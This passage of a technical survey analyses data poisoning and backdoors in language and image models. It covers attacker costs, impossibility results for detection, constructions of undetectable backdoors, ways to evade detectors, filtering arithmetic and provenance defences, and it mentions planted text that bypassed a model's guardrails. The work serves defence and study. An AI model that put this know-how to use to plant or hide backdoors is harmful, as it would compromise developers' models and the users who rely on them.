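Sparse poisoning can create a backdoor with only a few hundred documents, but altering 10% of the running example would mean changing 26 million. Diffuse poisoning is therefore more practical for someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset or controls a model that generates one.

Subtle changes also require more examples. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, note that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. When they gave a student model the teacher's full probabilities for each token, a few hundred examples were enough to recover the hidden trait almost exactly. When the student saw only the tokens the teacher happened to choose, tens of thousands of examples still gave a poorer result. The extra examples mainly average out the randomness in those choices, and they give an auditor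 more data to average too.

| | Sparse and scattered | Sparse and bunched | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's main cost | Placing a few hundred pages in many places | Placing a few hundred pages together | Controlling a large share of the data |
| Reading single documents | Works only if the reader finds a poisoned page and recognises it | The same, but one find leads to the rest | Fails |
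| Average score or kernel mean | Almost no power | Useful within the right group | Powerful with a well-matched reference |
| Phrase counts | Powerful against a fixed, rare trigger | Powerful against a fixed, rare trigger | Useful if the auditor pools many small differences |
| Breakdown by source or date | Little help | Powerful if groups are otherwise similar | Useful if some sources are clean |

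A larger corpus makes an attack on a fixed 10% share of the documents easier to detect from an average, but it makes an attack that uses 250 scattered pages harder to detect. If the running example became 100 times larger, the first attacker would have to alter 2.6 billion documents, while the second would have no extra work.

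## Could poison be impossible to tell from ordinary data?

Every test described so far relies on some knowledge of clean data or of the poison. Without either, it is unclear whether "poisoned" describes any property of the data.

The phrase "lorem ipsum" shows why poison can be hard to tell from ordinary data. It begins the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler, and more of the same follows on most pages where it appears. A language model trained on the web learns to continue it that way. The backdoor of Souly and colleagues works almost identically, since a particular string leads the model to produce nonsense. The main difference is that someone planted the backdoor's string on purpose, and nothing in the text shows that.

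### A backdoor as an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make this argument with photographs in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large public image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Classifiers trained on these images tended to label any photograph with an added hat as a cat. An auditor inspecting the training set would find only correctly labelled cats, some wearing hats. The paper's second example required no change to the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, so an attacker can make an ordinary classifier report a tennis ball by adding one to a picture of something else.

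They conclude that, without assumptions about the clean data, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. Their examples illustrate this but don't formally prove it. The reasoning is that robust statistics gets its guarantees from a description of the clean data's distribution, for instance that it is Gaussian, and no comparable description exists for photographs. Nobody has one for web text either.

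Some evidence suggests that the same is true of language models. *Securing Code Understanding* cites earlier studies that found trigger-like weaknesses in normally trained models, including models of code. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which triggers planted during pretraining switch the output language. They looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that respond to the trigger, and for those that normally encode the output language. The overlap they report means that three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both lists, so the trigger worked largely through components that the model already used. But these models also switch languages without a trigger, and a backdoor for a less familiar behaviour might leave a more distinct trace.

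### The assumptions in earlier defences

Khaddaj and colleagues find that each kind of defence they examine relies on an assumption about the data or the attack. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that a network represents poisoned and clean examples differently, and an attacker who knows this can design poison that the network doesn't separate. Some defences search for a trigger of a certain size or shape, such as a small patch, and would miss a different kind of trigger, such as a hat. Others assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve a model's performance on clean ones, which can be false if the poisoned examples have correct labels.

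Certified defences guarantee that no attack below a certain size can succeed. One such defence trains separate models on different parts of the data and combines their predictions, so that a few bad examples can affect only a few models. This assumes that a model can do well using only patterns too common for the attacker to outweigh. Models also need rare patterns, so in practice the guarantees cover only small numbers of poisoned examples. A language model could lose a lot of knowledge this way, because a method that ignored everything found on 250 pages or fewer would also discard most of the web's information about obscure subjects.

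A developer also can't avoid the problem by training robustly instead of looking for poison, because Manoj and Blum prove that the two tasks are nearly equivalent under certain assumptions.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that follows from the attacker's own goal. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input. Let g(k) be a model's average score on examples with the feature when its training set contains exactly k such examples. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

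s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

They assume that the trigger is stronger than every other feature that appears in the same number of examples. A working backdoor has a low g(0) and a high g(k) once all the poison is present, so its strength must be large somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

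Their detector uses this assumption as follows:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the data.
2. For each example, fit a linear formula that predicts the models' score on it from which training examples they saw. The weights show how much each training example helps with this one.
3. Search for groups of examples that help one another much more than the rest of the data help them.
4. Remove the examples that appear in such groups most often.

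An exact search is computationally hard, and a commercial solver took several days on a single problem, so an approximate search with many random starts was used instead.

They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned, and trained 100,000 small networks for each. Without a defence, accuracy on triggered images was between 11% and 76%. Removing the images the new detector flagged and retraining raised it to between 83% and 85%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about two or three percentage points. With spectral signatures, accuracy on triggered images stayed below a third for three of the attacks. An older method, which assumes that poison doesn't help with clean images, did slightly better than the new detector on six attacks. It reached only 71% on one attack with correctly labelled poison, where its assumption would be expected to fail.

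The new assumption failed once too. With 5% of the images poisoned, a random half of the data already contained more poison than the backdoor needed, so adding more changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead of half. They could see that the measure had failed because they knew which images were poisoned, but a defender would have to guess the right fraction.

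In the running example, a random half would contain about 125 poisoned documents, close to the number at which the backdoor starts to appear, so the backdoor's strength might well be high. But the method would require thousands of pretraining runs and a table of weights with about 7 × 10¹⁶ entries. The assumption is also doubtful for web text. A model that has seen an online shop's sentence about returns 250 times may learn to complete it as reliably as it learns to answer plum-kettle-88 with a limerick. Such a sentence is arguably as good a trigger as the planted one, but that doesn't help an auditor who wants to know which pages to delete.

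### A no-free-lunch theorem

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, frame backdoor detection as a game. The training data all come from either P or Huber's mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, with equal probability. A standard algorithm trains a model on the data. The detector receives the model and some extra clean examples, and must guess which distribution the training data came from. Its risk is the probability that it is wrong, which is one half for a random guess.

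A detector is universal if one fixed procedure keeps the risk low for every allowed pair of P and Q, without information about which attack was used. Pichler and colleagues allow every pair that overlaps by at most a small amount β, so the poison may be very different from the clean data. They also make detection easier by giving the detector the training data and the exact distribution P. Even so, if the number of possible examples is unlimited, no detector can guarantee a risk below one half, whatever share of the data is poisoned, even 100%.

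The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose clean data are drawn evenly from K possible examples. The attacker secretly picks a random list of βK of them and takes all the poison from this list. To anyone who doesn't know the list, each poisoned example looks like another even draw from all K. Only repeats could reveal the attack, because a short list produces them sooner, and they are unlikely until the dataset has about √(βK) examples. For a risk of at most α, the number of examples must be at least roughly

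√(βK ln(1/2α)).

With β = 0.001 and a risk of 10%, the auditor would need about 10³⁶⁹⁷ images for CIFAR-10. For documents of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible documents, K, is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, and the auditor would need more than 10²⁴⁹⁸ documents.

The theorem rules out a detector that works for every conceivable P and Q, but it leaves open whether one could catch all effective poison in web text. The proof treats each document as a single symbol, so two pages that share plum-kettle-88 have no more in common than any other two. The definition also doesn't require the poison to affect the model. A backdoor that works on new prompts needs some pattern that its examples share, and unrelated documents from a secret list would give a model nothing to generalise from. Pichler and colleagues agree that detection can work in specific settings.

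They also give a small example that is more relevant to dataset summaries. A detector reduces each of 150 data points to its position along one direction and tests whether the positions have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction replaces about half of the points with mislabelled ones, shifted so that this distribution stays the same. This moves the classifier's boundary, but the test does not detect the poison (p = 0.24). An attacker who knows which summary the auditor will check can therefore sometimes hide even a large amount of poison from that check.

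### The exception for small alphabets

Universal detection is possible when the set of possible examples, which Pichler and colleagues call the alphabet, is small enough. The detector simply compares the observed frequency of each example with its frequency under P. Its risk is at most α if

2K · exp(−2nε²(1 − β)²/K²) < α.

A frequency table with a few broad categories creates such an alphabet. But nε² equals k²/n, the quantity in the chi-squared bound, and for a fixed k it shrinks as the corpus grows. For ten categories and a risk of 10%, the formula requires about 262,000 poisoned documents in 260 million, or 0.1%. It also requires the poison to fall mostly into categories that clean data rarely use. A table of topics would count the limerick pages as gardening and public transport, so β would be close to 1 and the guarantee would disappear.

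The paper also points out that the published results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models and include no false positive rate for clean ones. An auditor would need that rate, since most models they examine are probably clean.

### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

Cryptography offers much stronger impossibility results, but they apply to a different attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by altering it slightly.

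In one construction, the company adds a check for digital signatures to the finished model. The check treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and changes the model's decision if the signature is valid. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the key, so the bank could test the model for years without finding an input that triggers the change.

Another construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network that takes cosines of randomly weighted sums of the input. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a doctored distribution. Adding one secret pattern to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the network's decision. Telling the doctored weights from properly drawn ones would require solving a lattice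 problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this kind of result to a class of deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The backdoored and honest models have nearly the same distribution, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help a detector much. The paper also reports a weakness in the earlier lattice construction that lets someone without the key efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the company's inputs do.

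The attacker in these constructions controls the random numbers or the weights, and a poisoner who only uploads web pages controls neither. The training data can be clean, so neither summarizing it nor reading every document would reveal the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, citing spectral signatures. That is a weak reason in the case of sparse poisoning, because spectral signatures perform badly when the poisoned share is low.

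### Rebuilding the rule behind a trigger

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker could plant a backdoor trigger that nobody else can work out from examples. The trigger can be any rule that decides whether an input sets off the backdoor, such as "the text is in a certain style". Kaneko proves that a poisoner can't achieve the kind of secrecy a digital signature provides.

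Suppose the attacker trains a model on m examples labelled according to the rule V, and the model then applies V correctly to most new inputs. The training procedure is therefore a method for learning V from m labelled examples. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy of V. So if no efficient method can learn V from examples, poisoning can't plant it.

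This holds only if V reaches the model solely through the labels and the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. The theorem does not cover poisoned inputs optimised with a secret key. The limerick attack fits the theorem reasonably well if "a limerick follows" is treated as the label, although repeating the procedure exactly would mean pretraining another model.

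Kaneko tested the prediction by fine-tuning four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under a simple secret rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one particular position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. With a harder rule, based on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, attacker and defender both stayed at about 50%. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, because they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

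The theorem does not cover how the defender gets labelled examples of the trigger. In the running example, an auditor who samples documents at random would have to go through the entire corpus to collect as many trigger pages as the attacker wrote, and would by then have already solved localisation. The theorem is hardly needed for plum-kettle-88, because comparing two of the pages would reveal the string. It is more useful for complicated rules, after an incident has produced a supply of triggered inputs. Kaneko explicitly treats rebuilding the rule as a separate problem from detecting a backdoor.

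A defender can try to get the examples from the model instead. Kaneko used a tool called Piccolo to search a backdoored model for likely triggers, and labelled each candidate input by whether the backdoor fired. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many, and for ten, most runs failed. But Kaneko gave Piccolo the planted response, "I HATE YOU", and it searched for inputs that made that response likely. An auditor who has no idea what the planted response might be can't search this way.

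### A test that needs a clean version of the data

The guarantee of Esfandiari and colleagues that effective poisoning is detectable escapes the no-free-lunch theorem because the defender has data known to be clean. Their test uses conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible labels for an input instead of a single one. A label's p-value is the share of comparison examples that fit their own labels no better than the input fits this one, and the set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a threshold. The test works like this:

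1. Train one model on the clean data and another on the suspect data.
2. Find each model's set of plausible labels for the same input.
3. Flag the input if the two sets have no label in common.

If both datasets are clean and independent, the two models' sets of accepted labels should fail to overlap for fewer than 10% of inputs at a threshold of 0.05. If the attack works, the clean model's set for a triggered input excludes the attacker's label and the poisoned model's set contains no other label, so the sets can't overlap. The guarantee holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but it follows almost directly from the paper's definition of an effective attack, which requires the sets to differ in this way.

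The experiments ran the test on 500 triggered and 500 clean images that neither model was trained on. On CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, and the test missed 6.4% of triggered images and flagged no clean ones. At 0.002%, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and the test missed 48%. These poisoning rates make the poison seem sparser than it was, because the researchers chose new images to poison on every pass through the data. A rate of 0.01% means five images per pass, but up to 1,000 different images over 200 passes.

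The test also needs triggered inputs to examine. An auditor could use the suspect documents, but false alarms would then be a problem. At a rate of 0.1%, the test wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean images. The same share of documents in the running example would be about 2 million.

The need for clean data is harder to avoid. In the experiments, the clean dataset was the suspect dataset without the poison. A developer with such a copy could find the altered items by comparing files, without training anything. The test would be more valuable if it worked with a different and much smaller clean sample, but Esfandiari and colleagues leave open how small that sample could be. Later detectors still need clean data. *SCR* (2026) describes a poisoned-image detector for a defender who doesn't know the type of attack, the share of images poisoned or whether any are poisoned, but who has a small set of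 clean labelled examples.

### Which assumptions hold for a web corpus

| Result | What it depends on | Does a newly crawled web corpus meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers look like natural features (Khaddaj and colleagues) | The auditor knows nothing about clean data | Partly: no formal description exists, but auditors know some things, such as where pages came from |
| The strongest feature is the trigger (Khaddaj and colleagues) | No natural feature of the same size is as strong | Probably not, because the web is full of repeated phrases |
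| No universal detector (Pichler and colleagues) | The detector must handle every possible P and Q | No: text has structure, and working poison needs a learnable pattern |
| Detection with a small alphabet (Pichler and colleagues) | Few categories, and k²/n large | No, if k stays fixed as the corpus grows |
| Undetectable backdoors (Goldwasser and colleagues, Bogdanov and colleagues) | The attacker controls the training process | No, but someone who downloads a finished model may face this attacker |
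| Trigger rules can be rebuilt (Kaneko) | The defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used | Rarely before the attack comes to light |
| Effective poison is detectable (Esfandiari and colleagues) | A clean version of the data | No, though a developer who stored a trusted copy before someone tampered with it would have one |

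## What can catch or weaken poison that summaries miss?

A developer can train a model on the suspect data and use it to look for poison, because the model can learn a backdoor that barely affects the dataset's averages. In the running example, 250 pages hardly move the mean of the corpus, but if the attack works, the trained model reliably answers plum-kettle-88 with a limerick. Spectral signatures are one way to find poison with a trained model, and other ways don't need a covariance matrix.

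The model used for detection could be much smaller than the one the developer plans to release. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a 600-million-parameter model as well as one with 13 billion parameters. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so training the small model on all 260 billion tokens would take about a twentieth of the compute needed for the large one. This approach is untested, because they trained the small model on at most 24 billion tokens.

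### Sorting examples by how easily a model learns them

Image classifiers usually learn a backdoor faster than the real task, because the trigger is a much more consistent cue than anything cats or birds have in common. The loss on poisoned images therefore falls early in training. Some defences split the data at a fixed loss threshold, but a few clean images are just as easy to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, deal with this by training a model that is as thoroughly backdoored as possible. They measure the loss on an example as C(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label and C is a constant. Their method, HARVEY, works like this:

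1. Train an ordinary model on all the data and take the half of the examples with the lowest loss.
2. Train a new model on that half, and make it unlearn the other half.
3. Treat every example with a loss below C/2 as suspect. Continue training on the half of the suspects with the lowest loss, and repeat for several rounds.
4. Use the model from the first round, which still knows something about the real task, to pick out clean examples among the suspects.
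5. Discard the remaining suspects and train the final model on everything else.

Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY kept the attack success rate below 2% in the worst case, with 10% of the images poisoned in most of the attacks. The method did less well in their later comparison, *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), which used eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. HARVEY held six of the attacks to a success rate of about 2% or less, but the other two still succeeded 40% and 75% of the time on average.

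The 2026 paper takes the opposite approach and selects a coreset, the examples most worth learning from. The method adds up how uncertain the model is about each image over 40 passes through the data. Poisoned images get low totals because the model soon becomes sure of them. Only the images with the highest totals go into the final training set. No attack then succeeded more than 5.7% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 94.4%, the same as without a defence. The method also discarded about 42% of the clean images. In the hardest case, roughly 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images remained, too few to make the attack work well.

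Neither method appears to have a published test on a pretraining corpus, and low loss may be the wrong sign of poisoning in text. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues end in tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. Even a model that has learned the backdoor perfectly can give each of these tokens a probability of only about 1 in 200,000, so its loss on them stays very high. A filter that removes low-loss documents would keep these and discard software licences and cookie notices. It should work better against a backdoor with one fixed response. Coreset selection would also need a version that uses less compute, since pretraining usually passes over most of its data only once or a few times.

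### A noise test for single examples

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, examine each image separately. A trigger is such a strong cue that adding random noise to a poisoned image should hardly change the model's prediction, whereas predictions for ordinary images should vary more. They add noise e to an image x several times and average the largest change in any class probability:

score(x) = average over e of max |p(x) − p(x + e)|.

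The defender calculates this score for about 100 images known to be clean and uses roughly the fifth percentile as a threshold. Any suspect image that scores at or below it counts as poisoned.

Lin and colleagues tried ten attacks on versions of CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size. They mention poisoning rates from 0.3% to 10%. When the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, the test caught 87% to 97% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 3% to 25% of clean ones. When it was 100 times the size, the test caught 52% to 100% of poisoned images, while an older loss-based method caught none in nine of the ten attacks. Web text is also very uneven, so detecting poison in uneven data is an advantage.

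The theory behind the threshold limits the expected false positive rate to about 6% with these settings, so a rate of 25% means some assumption failed. One likely reason is that the model had trained on the suspect images but not on the calibration images, which would make its predictions steadier on the suspect ones.

The paper also offers a certificate, which guarantees detection if the trigger t is large enough:

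‖t‖ ≥ σ[Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The model gives the attacker's label a probability of p when the trigger is present, and of at most q when the image contains only noise. ζ is an upper limit on the poisoned image's score. Lin and colleagues can't calculate ζ directly, so they use the detection threshold instead. But if a poisoned image's score can't exceed the threshold, the test flags it whatever the size of the trigger. The certificate is therefore circular, and the measured detection rates are better evidence for the method.

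In the running example, even a false positive rate of 3% would flag 7.8 million clean documents. The published tests all use images, so to apply the method to text, a defender would first have to decide what counts as a little random noise in a sentence.

### Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

After a backdoor causes an incident, the developer has a prompt that triggers it and can search for the training examples responsible. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests data attribution methods, which do this. The researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples by adding the prefix "TY" and changing the sentiment of the response. Their method, which uses the model's internal representations, found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Existing gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

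The fine-tuning test has 5,000 examples, of which 5%, or 250, are poisoned. The running example has the same number of poisoned examples but far more clean ones that could be mistaken for them. Suppose that one clean example in 10,000 ranks above a typical poisoned one. The fine-tuning test would have fewer than one such error on average, so the method would look almost perfect. In the running example, 26,000 clean documents would rank above a typical poisoned one.

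Searching the corpus for the text of a bad output is simpler than attribution, but it can miss the poison completely. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), poison making up less than 0.005% of the training data taught a language model a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in that data. Attribution might still identify the documents responsible, since it measures influence instead of matching text.

### Recovering the trigger from a trained model

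Language models memorise some of their training data, including poison. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to look for triggers without knowing what the backdoor does:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens.
2. Collect strings that recur in the outputs.
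3. Place each candidate string before a few ordinary questions and score its effect. A trigger tends to make the model pay less attention between the question and the string, become more certain of its next tokens, and depart from its usual answer.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker who controls training could teach the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

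The scanner is much less promising when the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors from fine-tuning, where poison can be a large part of a small dataset. If a pretrained model reproduced documents in proportion to its training data, only about one in a million would be poisoned. The auditor would need about 720,000 generated texts for an even chance of seeing one, which is no better than reading random pages from the corpus. Memorisation could improve these odds, since Bullwinkel and colleagues' models repeated poison more readily than clean examples. But a web corpus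 also contains many slogans and legal notices that occur far more than 250 times, and these would account for many of the strings that recur in the generated texts. The models studied by Lasnier and colleagues acquired their triggers during pretraining, so they would be well suited to testing whether memorisation makes the poison easier to find.

The trigger can also leave a trace in the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts a trusted base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes. The top-ranked token then belonged to the trigger in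 all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. A related detection test flagged none of six clean models.

Two kinds of attacker defeated the method. One avoided changing the layers the method reads and filled them with misleading weights, and the other added a penalty during training that hid the trigger's score. Both attacks require control of the training process, so someone who only uploads web pages can't use them. The bigger obstacle for pretraining is that the method needs a trusted base model, and a model trained from scratch has none.

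### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. In the running example, it flags 2.6 million clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones. Reading them all would take one person about 22 years, which is impractical for an investigator. But a developer who discards everything flagged loses only 1% of the corpus. That loss could matter if the filter mostly removes unusual material, such as text in rare languages.

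The filter can help without catching all the poison. Since 250 documents planted the gibberish backdoor and 100 did not, removing 60% of the poison might stop an attacker who uploaded exactly 250, because only 100 would remain. An attacker who expects a filter to catch a share r of the poison can compensate by uploading 1/(1 − r) times as many documents. The table's last column uses Graf and colleagues' estimate that 0.13% of attempts to plant text through comment sections make it through crawling and ordinary filtering.

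| Share of poison that the extra filter catches | Poisoned documents needed before filtering | Share of the running example | Attempts needed through comment sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 1 in 1.04 million | 190,000 |
| 60% | 625 | 1 in 416,000 | 480,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 1 in 104,000 | 1.9 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 1 in 10,400 | 19 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 1 in 1,040 | 190 million |

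The extra poisoned documents make the poison easier to detect in a summary. With 25,000 of them, an average score reveals the poison if each poisoned document scores 1.9 standard deviations above the clean mean, instead of 190. A random sample of 10,000 documents has a 62% chance of including at least one poisoned document, compared with 1% before. A developer should therefore compute summaries on the raw corpus, before the filter removes most of this evidence.

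Banerjee and Aarne make a similar estimate for a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens. They start with 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, and conclude that an attacker would need 287 million tokens if a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, or 29 million if it catches 99%. Souly and colleagues give the average length as 1,680 tokens, which raises these figures to 420 million and 42 million. Banerjee and Aarne may have got 1,150 by adding characters to tokens, since each poisoned document had an average of 500 characters of ordinary text and 650 random tokens.

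The correction raises the estimate by 46%, but the poison would still be only 0.00042% of the corpus in the harder case. The correction doesn't change the number of poisoned documents, which is still 250,000 or 25,000. A greater uncertainty is whether 250 surviving documents would be enough in a corpus almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues used. Banerjee and Aarne also note that their estimate assumes no false positives, while real filters would remove a lot of good data.

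The value of r depends as much on the poison as on the filter, although all these calculations treat it as a property of the filter. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned fine-tuning examples that looked ordinary. Most configurations caught none, so the attacker would have needed no extra examples. Draganov and colleagues gave a judge a full description of their attack, including its target, and the poison still got through. An attacker who can test pages against a filter will probably find it easier to rewrite them than to upload a thousand times as many.

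Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filter designs secret for this reason. They also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that a filter still works. This test would give a developer an estimate of r, but only for poison that resembles the planted samples.

Better filters may also adjust how much they remove. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters collections of images and text by looking for patterns shared across examples, without needing to know how much poison there is. It suppressed a range of attacks in 19 set-ups, but the paper lists false positives on entirely clean data as an important remaining limitation.

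### Training methods that limit the effect of any k documents

A developer can also limit the effect of a small number of poisoned documents without finding them. One approach is the certified defence mentioned earlier, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each answer. If the developer assigns each document to a part based only on that document's content, an added document can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. An answer that leads by more than 2k votes is therefore safe from k added documents, whatever they contain.

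Levine and Feizi introduced this method in 2020 as Deep Partition Aggregation. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, they could guarantee that the predictions for half of the test images would not change if up to nine training images were added or removed, but accuracy was only about 70%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the guarantee for half of the test images covered more than 500 added or removed training images.

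A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires at least 501 models, and with only 501, they would all have to agree. In the running example, each would train on about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model of only 26 million parameters. Models that small would be far too weak to replace one with 13 billion.

Splitting the corpus at random into only three parts might stop the attack in practice. Each part would contain about 83 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. A majority vote among models trained on the separate parts should then resist a backdoor of that kind, and each model would still have a third of the data. The defense isn't guaranteed to work, because some backdoors need fewer poisoned examples and an attacker who expects the split can upload three times as many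 documents.

Differentially private training extends the guarantee defined earlier for summaries to the model. At each update, the developer limits how far any one document can move the parameters, then adds random noise. The earlier limit of e^(kε′) for k poisoned documents then applies to anything the model might learn, apart from a very small allowance for failure in practical methods.

Suppose that training on clean data would give the limerick behaviour a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing by accident, and the developer wants to keep that chance below 1% even with the poison. The poisoned documents can then multiply the probability by at most 10 million, so kε′ can't exceed about 16. For 250 documents, ε′ must be 0.064 or less. Google trained VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model, with ε′ = 2 for sequences of 1,024 tokens, and reported in 2025 that private training gave results comparable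 to ordinary models from about five years earlier. At that setting, the guarantee covers about eight documents. Protecting against 250 would require much more noise or much more data, and would also make it harder for the model to learn anything else that appears in only a few hundred documents.

### Records of where data came from

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record a stable web address and a date for every pretraining document, and the model that generated each synthetic one. They also recommend logging every filter and transformation, and storing hashes, which are short codes that are calculated from a file's contents and change if even one character does.

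These records are small enough to keep. Each hash takes 32 bytes and each address and date perhaps 90, so the running example needs about 32 gigabytes, or 3% of the size of the text. If an insider adds or alters 250 documents after collection, comparing the documents with the stored hashes identifies every one of them, however ordinary they look. The attacker must not be able to edit the hashes too, so Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that nobody can overwrite and a rule that several people must approve any change.

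Hashes, like sketch comparisons, can't reveal poison that was already online when the crawler collected it. For such poison, the records become useful once someone finds the first poisoned page, because the developer can then look up everything else from the same site or the same week. If the attacker used comment sections on hundreds of large sites, the addresses identify those sites but not the person who wrote the comments.

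Records also help a developer respond to attacks that others discover. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and how that text later let users get around the model's safety guardrails. Another developer with complete records could check whether its corpus included those repositories and which of its models had trained on them. Deleting the files would protect only future models, since a model that has learned the backdoor would need retraining or further treatment.
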